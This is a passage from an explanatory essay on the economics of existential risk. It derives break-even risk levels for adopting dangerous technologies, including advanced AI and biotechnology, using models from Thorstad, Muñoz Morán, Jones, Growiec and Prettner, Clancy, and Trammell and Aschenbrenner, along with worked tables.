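A technology can also stay dangerous for several centuries and then become safe. Let T be the number of centuries it stays dangerous, and let H = h1 + d be the total hazard during that time. After T centuries, the hazard falls to h1.

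During the dangerous period, civilization can expect to live through (1 − e^(−HT))/H centuries, which is the area under the survival curve up to time T. It reaches the end of the period with probability e^(−HT) and can then expect another 1/h1 centuries. The technology path is therefore worth

v1 × [(1 − e^(−HT))/H + e^(−HT)/h1].

This is a weighted average of v1/H, the value if the danger never ended, and v1/h1, the value if the technology were harmless. The weight on v1/h1 is the chance that civilization survives until the danger ends. As T grows, that chance approaches zero and the average approaches v1/H, the value in the standing-hazard model. If T shrinks toward zero while the accumulated danger dT stays fixed, civilization spends almost no time in the dangerous period and survives it with probability e^(−dT). If we write that probability as 1 − p, the value becomes (1 − p) × v1/h1,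 as in the one-time-risk model.

For the technology with a 20 percent risk in its first century, the formula gives these values:

| How long the danger lasts | Chance of outlasting it | Value of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 80% | 8,001v0 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 3,291v0 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 1,103v0 |
| 20 centuries | 1.1% | 157v0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 45v0 |
| Forever | 0 | 45v0 |

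Forgoing the technology is worth 1,000v0. Adopting it is worth 1,103v0 if the danger lasts ten centuries and 890v0 if it lasts eleven, so adopting is better only if the danger lasts less than about ten and a half centuries. A danger that ends after fifty centuries is practically as bad as a permanent one, because only about one civilization in 74,000 would survive it.

### The break-even risk for each length of danger

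The same formula gives the highest first-century risk worth accepting from the technology for a given T. The table lists these values, assuming that the hazard then stays the same until the danger ends. Both columns are for a technology that makes each century ten times better, with h0 at 0.001. In the right-hand column, the technology also removes nearly all other danger.

| How long the danger lasts | Other dangers stay the same (h1 = 0.001) | Nearly all other danger disappears (h1 = 0.000001) |
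|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 90% | 99.99% |
| 10 centuries | 21% | 60% |
| 100 centuries | 2.6% | 9% |
| Forever | 0.9% | 1% |

The acceptable risk per century falls steeply down the middle column, but the acceptable risk over the whole dangerous period hardly changes as long as that period is finite. It is 90 percent for a danger lasting one or ten centuries and 93 percent for one lasting a hundred. A civilization that needs a one-in-ten chance of surviving ten centuries needs about a 79 percent chance of surviving each one, so it can accept a risk of about 21 percent per century.

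The total is slightly higher when the dangerous period lasts a hundred centuries, because life during that period also has value. At the break-even point, civilization's expected future includes about 34 centuries during the dangerous period and 66 after it. When the dangerous period is shorter, nearly all the value comes after it.

Removing the background danger makes a successful outcome a thousand times more valuable, but a civilization benefits only if it outlasts the technology's own danger. No civilization can do that if the technology's danger never ends, so the bottom entry rises only from 0.9 to 1 percent, by as much as the background danger falls.

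Even where the danger ends, the acceptable hazard rises much more slowly than the value of success. If most of the value comes after the danger, the acceptable hazard per century is roughly ln(R)/T, where ln is the natural logarithm, R is again the value of success relative to forgoing, and T is the length of the danger in centuries. The logarithm is 2.3 when R is 10 and 9.2 when R is 10,000, so a thousandfold increase in R raises the acceptable hazard only about fourfold. For a fixed hazard, the longest acceptable danger also grows about fourfold. At 20 percent per century, it rises from ten and a half centuries to about 41.

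Someone who defends a gamble by pointing to an enormous future therefore needs to explain when the danger will end, and assuming an even larger future is no substitute for that explanation.

### Thorstad's equation for the time of perils

Thorstad uses a model with the same structure for a different purpose. His question is how much it is worth to reduce existential risk from any source, and his peril is a condition of the whole world rather than of one technology. The risk is r per century for N centuries and then drops to a lower level, rl. In whole centuries, the future is worth

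v × [(1 − (1 − r)^N) × (1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × (1 − rl)/rl].

As in the continuous version, this is an average of a permanently dangerous future and a safe one, weighted by the chance of reaching safety.

Suppose that people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18 percent, and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises from 80 to 82 percent, which is an increase of one fortieth. Since Thorstad counts only completed centuries, everything in the model depends on surviving this one, and the cut is worth one fortieth of the whole future. For a cut by any fraction f, his formula for the gain is

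fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − rl)/rl.

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the peril and can never exceed fv. Everything larger has to come from the part after it, which is the improved prospect of reaching safety. Thorstad's table gives the gain from a cut of one tenth when the risk during the peril is 20 percent per century:

| Risk per century after the peril | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
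|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

One sentence in the working paper gives the gain as 160 centuries for a two-century peril with a later risk of 0.1 percent, and *High risk, low reward* repeats it. The formula and the table both give 16 centuries for that case. The figure of 160 is for a later risk of 0.01 percent.

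The risk this century is 20 percent in every cell, yet the value of reducing it varies by a factor of 1,600. Along the bottom row, the value falls from 160 centuries to a tenth of a century as the period of peril lengthens. The Simple Model gives the same tenth of a century for a risk that never falls. Making the later risk ten times lower multiplies the gain from reaching safety by ten, but about ten more centuries of peril cancel that improvement, because only 80 percent of civilizations survive each of them.

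Thorstad concludes that reducing risk can have astronomical value only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterward is very low. *High risk, low reward* shows why length matters with the example of a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, the person has a 64 percent chance of surviving and can then expect a long life, so spending a great deal on safety makes sense. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to make their remaining time as happy as possible.

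The table also shows that adding risk loses the most value when the world is about to become safe. A technology that raised this century's risk from 20 to 22 percent, and changed nothing else, would lower the chance of survival by the same fortieth. The loss would be 16 centuries of value if the world were two centuries away from a lasting risk of 0.1 percent, but only a tenth of a century if it were fifty centuries away.

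### Other paths that risk could take

Risk could also fall gradually, or fall and rise again. Muñoz Morán extends the model to any path of risk and any path of value, with years instead of centuries as the unit. The value of each year is multiplied by the chance of surviving every year up to and including it, and the expected value of the future is the sum of the results:

(1 − r1)v1 + (1 − r1)(1 − r2)v2 + (1 − r1)(1 − r2)(1 − r3)v3 + …

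Here the subscripts number the years, so r2 is the risk in the second year and v2 is the value of that year.

In Muñoz Morán's worked example, the world faces a 20 percent risk of ending over the next hundred years, or about 0.22 percent a year. The risk then falls to 0.01 percent a year. Every year has the same value, and the world ends after 10,000 years in any case. Under these assumptions, the future is worth about 5,117 years, and halving the risk for the next five years adds 28.6 years. If the risk stayed at 0.22 percent a year, the same effort would add only about 2.5 years. Without the 10,000-year limit, it would add about 45 years in the case where risk falls.

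Muñoz Morán also considers "great filters", periods of unusually high risk that a civilization has to get through to last. The time of perils is the case with one filter. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of the work, counts 20 scenarios, which combine four paths of risk with five paths of value. The table shows eight. Each figure is the gain, in years of the world at its 2023 value, from cutting the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years.

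| Path of risk | Value stays constant | Value grows cubically |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.0005 | 0.34 |
| Gradually decaying risk | 0.0005 | 0.56 |
| Two filters | 0.0073 | 44,100 |
| One filter (time of perils) | 0.0089 | 54,600 |

Cubic growth makes the effort about 680 times more valuable under constant risk and about six million times more valuable if the risk falls after one filter. The break-even table shows the same pattern, since a larger prize mattered there only if civilization could outlast the danger.

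With Muñoz Morán's settings, a gradually decaying risk gives almost the same result as a constant one when value doesn't grow. But the result depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the technology with a 20 percent risk in its first century has a hazard that decays exponentially instead of stopping at a fixed date. Adopting it is worth about 6,400v0 if the hazard halves every century, but only about 410v0 if it halves every ten centuries, in which case forgoing the technology is better. The break-even halving time is about seven centuries. Two people could therefore agree on the risk this century and that it will fall steadily toward zero, but disagree about whether to adopt the technology because they expect the risk to fall at different speeds.

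### When the danger comes back

A second filter lowers the gain in Muñoz Morán's table by only 18 or 19 percent, because most civilizations that get through the first filter also get through the second. An effort that lasted 2,000 years would be worth more with two filters than with one, since it would still be reducing the risk when the second filter arrived.

Further filters would matter more. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* includes a possible future in which AI that shares human goals brings civilization through the present peril, but a later filter ends it. There could also be more than two filters. Suppose that adopting the technology led to a series of them, each a single event with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and that the first came immediately. If another followed every hundred centuries, adopting would be worth about 2,800v0, still more than forgoing. If another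 followed every ten centuries, it would be worth about 380v0. Forgoing becomes the better choice when the filters are less than about 28 centuries apart.

A 20 percent risk is far below the 90 percent that would be acceptable for a single filter. But an endless series of filters acts like a standing hazard, much as Häggström's repeated AI releases do.

### What a forecast for one century leaves out

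Forecasts of existential risk often stop at 2100, so they cannot show whether a danger ends after that. Forecasts for several dates show a little more. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) draws on a tournament in which about 170 people forecast long-run dangers. Half were specialists in the subject and half were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting near-term events. Among other things, they estimated the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period.

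| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

The specialists' figures imply a hazard of about 0.36 percent a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.05 percent a year in the following half-century. The superforecasters' figures imply 0.06 percent and then 0.05 percent. The two groups' forecasts of the cumulative risk by 2100 differ by a factor of about 2.6, but the specialists' annual hazard falls sharply after 2050, while the superforecasters' barely changes. These figures are weak evidence about any individual's view, because medians for different dates can come from different people. A pandemic that kills 1 percent of humanity is also far short of an existential catastrophe.

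Clancy's own model is about whether to speed up science as a whole. It treats the arrival of dangerous biotechnology as a sudden jump in annual risk, and the answer depends on the risk of extinction and the value of the long-run future. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times higher than the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, faster science does more harm than good under the specialists' forecasts if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Even with a permanent risk of 20 percent per century, the future would be worth about 450 years.

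Given the superforecasters' estimates, only someone who placed an extremely high value on the future would want to hold science back. In that case, whether the peril ends matters much more, because a future with permanently high risk is unlikely to be worth so much. Clancy also considers the possibility that science itself could end the peril. If it could, faster progress might reduce the total risk even while raising the annual risk, because civilization would spend fewer years in danger.

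## How do discounting and the value of extra wealth change the answer?

The formulas so far give a distant century the same weight as the present one. Economists usually discount the future, so that a benefit counts for less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 14 percent of a year now, and one life today outweighs 22,000 lives five hundred years from now. Economists also tend to measure how good a year is by how much people consume, and assume that an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor. Discounting can make a large permanent danger look acceptable, while the declining value of money can make even enormous wealth a poor reason to risk extinction.

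### Break-even risk with a discount rate

All rates from here on are per year, and v is the value of a year. If the discount rate is ρ, a year t years ahead has weight e^(−ρt). Civilization survives until then with probability e^(−ht), so the whole future is worth v/(h + ρ). Discounting therefore acts like an extra hazard that both paths share and no technology can remove.

Adding ρ to every hazard rate in the earlier formulas gives the new thresholds. For a one-time risk,

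p* = 1 − v0(h1 + ρ)/(v1(h0 + ρ)).

For a standing hazard,

d* = (h0 + ρ)v1/v0 − (h1 + ρ).

The table compares the thresholds with and without a discount rate of 2 percent. The background hazard h0 is 0.001 percent a year, the same as in the earlier cases.

| What the technology does | p*, no discounting | p*, 2% discounting | d*, no discounting | d*, 2% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes life twice as good (v1 = 2v0, h1 = h0) | 50% | 50% | 0.001% | 2.001% |
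| Does the same and removes all other danger (h1 = 0) | 100% | 50.02% | 0.002% | 2.002% |
| Only removes all other danger (v1 = v0, h1 = 0) | 100% | 0.05% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

In the top row, p* stays the same because discounting reduces the value of both futures by the same proportion. But d* rises 2,000-fold, to a hazard with an 86 percent chance of ending civilization within a century.

In the middle row, a perfectly safe future has infinite value without discounting, so any chance of reaching it justifies taking the risk. With discounting, removing such a small hazard adds almost no value, and p* falls to the level that the better quality of life alone justifies. The bottom row shows that a technology offering only protection must still be less dangerous than the threats it removes, whatever the discount rate.

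Discounting narrows the gap between a one-time risk and a standing hazard because they differ mainly in their effect on the distant future, which discounting gives little weight. A standing hazard d reduces the value of the technology path by a fraction d/(h1 + d + ρ), where ρ is the discount rate, so it does as much harm as a one-time risk of that size. A standing hazard of 1 percent a year is as bad as a one-time risk of 99.9 percent without discounting, but only 33 percent with a discount rate of 2 percent.

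At a discount rate of 2 percent, the two people who agreed on a 20 percent risk this century, but not on whether it would recur, would both adopt the technology. Forgoing it is worth about 50v0, while adopting it is worth about 400v0 if the danger comes once and about 450v0 if it recurs every century. The value is higher with a recurring danger because people can enjoy some good years before most of the danger arrives. A discount rate of only 0.024 percent a year would be enough for both to prefer adoption.

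### Where the discount rate comes from

The answer depends heavily on the rate at which we discount well-being, and Clancy sees few ethical reasons to give future people less weight. He mentions a rate of 0.2 percent a year from a report on the returns to research, and 1.1 percent from the longest-run recommendations in US government guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite much higher rates for how people actually behave, with a mean of about 33 percent a year in experiments and a rate of around 5 percent in models of whole economies.

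Growiec and Prettner show that the risk of extinction is a reason to discount. In their model, each person faces a constant risk of dying, and humanity faces a constant risk of extinction. A selfish person discounts at the sum of the two rates, since either death or extinction would prevent them from enjoying a later benefit. Someone who cares equally about every generation of a family that stays the same size discounts only at the extinction rate, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. A discount rate inferred from behavior may therefore already include some extinction risk, and adding h0 to it could count that risk twice.

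They reach the paradoxical conclusion that the greater the threat of extinction, the less reason people have to invest in preventing it. This is true of a reduction of fixed size, because cutting this year's risk by one percentage point saves less when civilization is unlikely to last long anyway. But a larger threat also leaves more risk to remove, so halving this year's hazard h gains an amount proportional to h/(h + ρ), which rises with h. In Thorstad's Simple Model, which has no discounting, the two effects cancel exactly.

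### What extra wealth is worth

The earlier cases assumed that a technology makes life two or ten times better. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much extra consumption could improve life, and how much existential risk that improvement would justify. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), starts from estimates that value the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that person might have left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

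The value of becoming richer depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption grows. At a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being cannot exceed a fixed limit.

Putting Jones's figures into the formula for p* gives the largest one-time risk worth taking for a permanent rise in consumption, if people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now:

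| Coefficient of risk aversion | Twice as rich | 10 times | 55 times | Infinitely rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 10% | 28% | 40% | 100% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 13% | 14.1% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

Even with logarithmic utility, consumption would have to rise about 400-fold to make life twice as good, and by a factor of more than 10^23 to make it ten times as good. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would make life only one sixth better. A technology might still improve life tenfold in ways that consumption doesn't measure. But expecting that much from economic growth alone requires assuming that the value of extra consumption declines unusually slowly.

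### Jones's first model: how long to use a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, society decides how many years to use an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a fixed chance of extinction. Once society stops, the danger is over and people keep their new wealth. For simplicity, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

Suppose the risk is 1 percent for each year of use. One more year of use then raises consumption by a tenth in every future year, but carries a 1 percent chance of losing all those years. This is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. That value starts at six years of consumption and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money.

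With logarithmic utility, a year of life reaches that value only when consumption has grown 55-fold. Society should therefore use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. With a coefficient of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, when the accumulated risk is 2 percent.

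If the risk is 2 percent a year, society should not use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility, because using it is worthwhile only if a year of life is worth less than five years of consumption, and it is already worth six. Jones made up both yearly risks for illustration, but he considers both well within the range of uncertainty.

The 40-year result favors using AI only weakly, because a two-in-three chance of a life that is two thirds better is worth about 12 percent more than life without AI. A safer AI would also lead society to accept more total risk, because people would use it for longer. If the extinction risk were 0.5 percent a year, the best choice under logarithmic utility would be to use AI for 140 years, with a 50 percent chance of extinction.

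People with different incomes should also disagree about the AI. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at two and a half years of their own consumption. If the extinction risk is 2 percent a year, that person should accept more than five years of use, for a total risk of about 10 percent, while the average American should accept none.

The discount rate doesn't affect any of these results, because it shrinks the gains from growth and the losses from extinction equally. This holds only because the danger ends when society stops using the AI. If AI instead makes people 55 times richer immediately but must keep running to maintain that wealth, then with logarithmic utility, d* is two thirds of h0 + ρ. A standing hazard of 1 percent a year is acceptable only if the discount rate is at least 1.5 percent. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent,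 the highest acceptable hazard is about 0.13 percent a year.

### Jones's second model: a single gamble

Jones's second model contains a one-time risk, and its threshold is p* in a more detailed form. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate may fall by half. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

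| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a coefficient of 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of 7.1 percent, half the 14.3 percent in the earlier table. The difference comes from ordinary growth, which would make people richer even without AI.

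Longer lives raise the threshold far more than wealth does when the coefficient is 2 or 3. Jones explains that lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", so the benefit doesn't shrink as people get richer. The mortality rate acts as a discount rate in his formula. Halving mortality reduces the combined rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which alone would justify a one-time risk of 25 percent.

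That result depends on longer lives adding to the population. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population larger. He checks the result in a world where the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population eventually doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. If the population stayed at eight billion, as in the earlier comparison with Bostrom's model, longer lives would add nothing to this total, and the acceptable risk would fall to what wealth alone justifies.

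The effect of caring more about the future also depends on whether mortality falls. Jones lowers the combined discount rate from 2 percent to 0.55 percent and assumes that AI brings infinite consumption. With a coefficient of 2 and no change in mortality, the threshold drops from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. People would eventually approach the ceiling on well-being without AI, so AI mostly brings the gains forward, while extinction would eliminate all later well-being. If AI also lowers the yearly death rate by half a percentage point, the same cut in the discount rate raises the threshold from 30 to 91 percent. The combined rate on the technology path is then 0.05 percent, which makes the future on that path worth about eleven times as much as it would be at 0.55 percent.

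The blogger harsimony (2024) argues in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* that an AI able to double lifespans could surely change birth rates too. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 52 percent if every additional person counts equally, 36 percent if well-being grows with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent if the value of each additional person falls faster still. The value of a larger population therefore matters as much here as the value of additional wealth. Like Häggström, harsimony warns against accepting such a risk repeatedly.

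Jones's models, like Bostrom's simplest model, treat the certain death of 10 percent of the population and a 10 percent chance of extinction as equally bad. He acknowledges that the thresholds might be lower for people who consider the extinction risk worse.

It may be worth spending a great deal to reduce even a risk below the threshold. In a follow-up paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified even if future generations are given no weight.

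### When the danger grows with wealth

In Jones's second model, civilization is safe from AI once it has survived the launch. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider dangers that appear later. They compare an economy that grows by 1.75 percent a year under human control with one that grows much faster after AI has taken over the main decisions. In their central case, the AI-run economy grows by 30 percent a year, the discount rate is 3 percent and the coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5.

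In that case, they find that a one-time risk of extinction is acceptable only below 0.28 percent. (One passage gives 0.0028 percent, but their table and discussion support the higher figure.) With logarithmic utility, the threshold is 45 percent.

The 0.28 percent threshold is far below Jones's, although a coefficient of 1.5 implies less risk aversion than his 2 or 3. Most of the difference comes from how well off people are assumed to be already. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level at which life has zero value. Their thresholds match a calculation in which people today consume about 47,000 times that level. Well-being is then within half a percent of its ceiling, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as Jones estimates, the same calculation would give a threshold of about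 16 percent. The 0.28 percent threshold is therefore weak evidence that ordinary risk aversion rules out the gamble.

When extinction is certain but delayed, discounting strongly affects whether growth is worth having. In the central case, growth of 30 percent is worth having if extinction comes at least 196 years after the AI takeover. With logarithmic utility, the required delay falls to 42 years. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, these delays rise to 3,567 and 267 years, respectively.

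Growiec and Prettner then let the hazard rise with consumption, as it might if rapid growth damaged the environment or spread dangerous technologies. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Exponential growth in consumption adds the same amount to the hazard every year, so extinction is eventually certain. They assume nobody acts to reduce the danger. If people spent enough of their wealth on safety, the hazard could rise and then fall, a path known as the existential risk Kuznets curve.

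With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 3 percent, the break-even hazard starts at about 0.9 percent a year and reaches 3.5 percent after a century. At those rates, civilization would last about 52 years on average and have an 11 percent chance of surviving the first hundred. The planner is indifferent between this and a future with no danger from AI because growth of 30 percent a year makes the early decades very rich and discounting makes the later centuries almost worthless.

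For a coefficient of 1.5, they conclude that society should never accept a hazard that rises in this way. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because faster growth with no danger would be an improvement, so some small danger must also be acceptable. Under their assumptions, the break-even hazard starts at about 0.004 percent a year.

In another version, the hazard rises toward a fixed maximum. The highest acceptable maximum in the central case is 0.0088 percent a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a permanent hazard of that size is as bad as a one-time risk of 0.29 percent, which is almost exactly the paper's threshold for one-time risk. With discounting, and with people already so close to the ceiling on well-being, it makes little difference whether the danger is one-time or ongoing.

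### Clancy's study of a one-year pause in science

Clancy uses forecasts instead of the invented risks in the economists' models, and he asks whether it would be better to pause science for a year. The pause would delay the arrival of dangerous biotechnology by a year, but it would also leave later generations slightly poorer and less healthy.

He introduces the tradeoff with a parent who wants a good life for a child and a grandchild. A year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime well-being by about 0.125 percent through higher income and 0.26 percent through better health, but it also exposes both descendants to one more year of danger. If the danger kills a fraction d of people each year, their combined expected loss is 2d, which equals the grandchild's gain when d is about 0.2 percent.

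Clancy uses a logarithmic utility function in which a year of life is worth two years of consumption, a third of Jones's estimate. With Jones's figure, the benefit from income would be a third as large, and the threshold would fall to about 0.15 percent. The threshold would change only modestly because most of the benefit comes through health, which Clancy measures in the same units as the danger.

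His full model covers the whole world and allows 74 years for research to reach the average person. The break-even increase in yearly mortality is 0.1545 percent in a simple version and 0.1315 percent in one with more realistic trends in health. For comparison, covid-19 killed a little over 0.1 percent of humanity in 2021.

The danger that Clancy infers from forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is well below that. The superforecasters' answers imply that an extra 0.0021 percent of people would die each year, and the biosecurity specialists' answers imply 0.0385 percent. If deaths short of extinction were the only concern, science should continue under either forecast.

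Extinction makes the choice harder. Clancy estimates that the superforecasters' answers imply an extinction risk of 0.00016 percent a year from engineered pathogens, and the specialists' answers 0.02286 percent. He then calculates how valuable the long-run future would have to be for a pause to break even, measured in years of the world's present well-being:

| Forecast | Simple health model | Realistic health model |
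|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 90,964 years | 18,967 years |
| Specialists | 472 years | 95 years |

These values are large because a one-year pause avoids very little extinction risk. With the superforecasters' rate and the realistic model, the net benefit of a year of science equals about eleven days of the world's present well-being. An extinction risk of one in 625,000 outweighs that benefit only if the future is worth nearly 19,000 years of present well-being.

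Clancy converts these values into discount rates by assuming that population stays constant and income grows 1 percent a year. A future worth 95 years corresponds to a rate of 1.4 percent, and one worth 18,967 years to a rate of about 0.05 percent. Someone who uses the US government's rate of 1.1 percent should therefore favor the pause if they accept the specialists' forecasts, but not if they accept the superforecasters'.

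Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risk estimates, and those most worried about AI also gave much higher chances of disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests general pessimism. Only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity. But the one-in-four chance that the specialists are right still matters a great deal, because weighting the two extinction rates accordingly gives about 0.006 percent a year. At that rate, a pause would break even if the future were worth roughly 500 years.

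Clancy calculates these thresholds by comparing one year of lost progress with one year of avoided danger, because he assumes that nobody can halt science for good. They are therefore not break-even hazards for giving up science permanently. He also assumes a 2 percent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply, most likely because of transformative AI. The biological danger ends when that happens, so it lasts 50 years on average.

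A hazard with yearly rate d and a yearly chance q of ending causes a catastrophe with probability d/(d + q), if nothing else ends civilization first. The specialists' rate therefore implies about a 1.1 percent chance of extinction over the whole peril, and the superforecasters' rate implies about 0.008 percent.

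## Does the danger come from building the technology or from living with it?

To use the break-even formulas, we must know which kind of danger a technology carries. One test is to imagine that people stop developing it but keep what they already have. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an EA Forum discussion of an early draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, asked what would happen if growth halted for 1,000 years. In the draft's model, the hazard would stay constant and the cumulative chance of extinction would keep rising. The commenter expected the hazard to drop close to zero because nobody would invent new dangerous technologies.

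The answer depends on the technology, and the 2024 version of the paper has a model for each case. Rates in this section are again per century.

### When risk depends on the level of technology

In the first of these models, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. A given level can include both dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines and quarantines. The hazard depends on the balance between them and is always above zero.

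If technology stops advancing, the hazard stays at its current level forever, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers of the past century again. If the world were set back often enough, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

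Faster progress is safer in this model because civilization spends less time at each dangerous level. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 per century at the levels of technology reached over the next two centuries, and practically zero after that. The cumulative hazard is 0.4, so civilization has a 67 percent chance of surviving. If technology advanced twice as fast, the dangerous period would last one century and the chance would be 82 percent. If technology stopped halfway, the hazard would stay at 0.2 per century and civilization would last another five centuries on average. If the hazard never falls toward zero, the chance of surviving forever is zero with or without a temporary acceleration.

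This argument for speed assumes that every technology affecting the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. The hazard after t centuries is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of dangerous technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 2 and civilization has a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, technology advances too fast for the safety measures to keep up, and a catastrophe is certain.

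A future that is certain to end in catastrophe can also be long. The restrained path in the worked cases is stagnant in this sense, yet it lasts 1,000 centuries on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly compare the chances of never having a catastrophe, but someone who maximizes expected value would also care about how long civilization lasts before one.

### When risk depends on development

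Risk may instead come from discovering and using new technologies whose effects nobody knows. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of building an AI with an unknown but immediate impact. If all the danger is of this kind, the hazard is zero whenever development stops.

The effect of speed on cumulative risk depends on an exponent, ζ (zeta). If s is the speed of development and b is the danger of the technologies that people are working on, the hazard before any policy response is b × s^ζ. The time needed to develop a given stretch of technology is proportional to 1/s, so the cumulative risk over that stretch is proportional to s^ζ/s, or s^(ζ−1). Faster development therefore lowers the cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

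We can think of each new technology as an experiment. If ζ is 1, two experiments are equally dangerous whether people run them together or one after the other. But ζ might be above 1 if running many experiments at once leaves people no time to learn from the early ones.

The table shows the chance of catastrophe over a stretch of development that carries a cumulative risk of 0.2 at normal speed. When ζ is zero, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, not on the speed of development.

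| ζ | Half speed | Normal speed | Double speed | Stopping for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 18% | 9.5% | Certain in the end |
| 0.5 | 25% | 18% | 13% | 0 |
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 18% | 33% | 0 |

At ζ = 0.5, slowing down makes the stretch more dangerous, but stopping removes the danger completely. At a hundredth of the normal speed, the hazard in each century is a tenth as high, but the stretch takes a hundred times as long and the chance of catastrophe rises to 86 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that stopping is the safest path whenever ζ is above zero, because civilization never reaches the more advanced technologies. The danger of slower development is therefore not a reason to reject relinquishment.

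Many technologies carry both kinds of danger. Suppose that one takes two centuries to develop. During that time, what already exists poses a hazard of 0.1 per century, and the experiments add a total risk of 0.2. The cumulative risk is 0.4. Doubling the speed lowers it only to 0.3, because the risk from the experiments stays the same. Stopping at the start avoids that risk but leaves the hazard of 0.1 per century in place permanently.

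### Jones's Russian-roulette model

Charles Jones worked out when a society should stop taking such risks. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) examines how growth theory changes when new technologies can kill people. In his "Russian roulette" model, from a 2013 draft, each generation lives for one period and decides whether to do research. Research has a high probability, 1 − π, of raising consumption by a fraction g, and a small probability, π, of causing a disaster that kills the generation. Without research, consumption stays the same and there is no danger.

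If u(c) is the well-being that comes from consumption c, and death counts as zero, research is worthwhile when

(1 − π) × u(c(1 + g)) > u(c).

For small gains, this means g has to be larger than π/(1 − π) times the value of a period of life, measured in periods of consumption. If the coefficient of risk aversion is 1 or more, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so eventually even a tiny risk isn't worth taking and research stops. If the coefficient is below 1, research can be worthwhile forever.

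For example, suppose each success raises consumption by 25 percent, π is 1 percent, and a period of life is worth six periods of consumption at the start. With a coefficient of 2, society should do research five times and then stop, for a total risk of about 5 percent. With logarithmic utility, it should do research 73 times, for a total risk of 52 percent. With a coefficient of 0.5, it should never stop.

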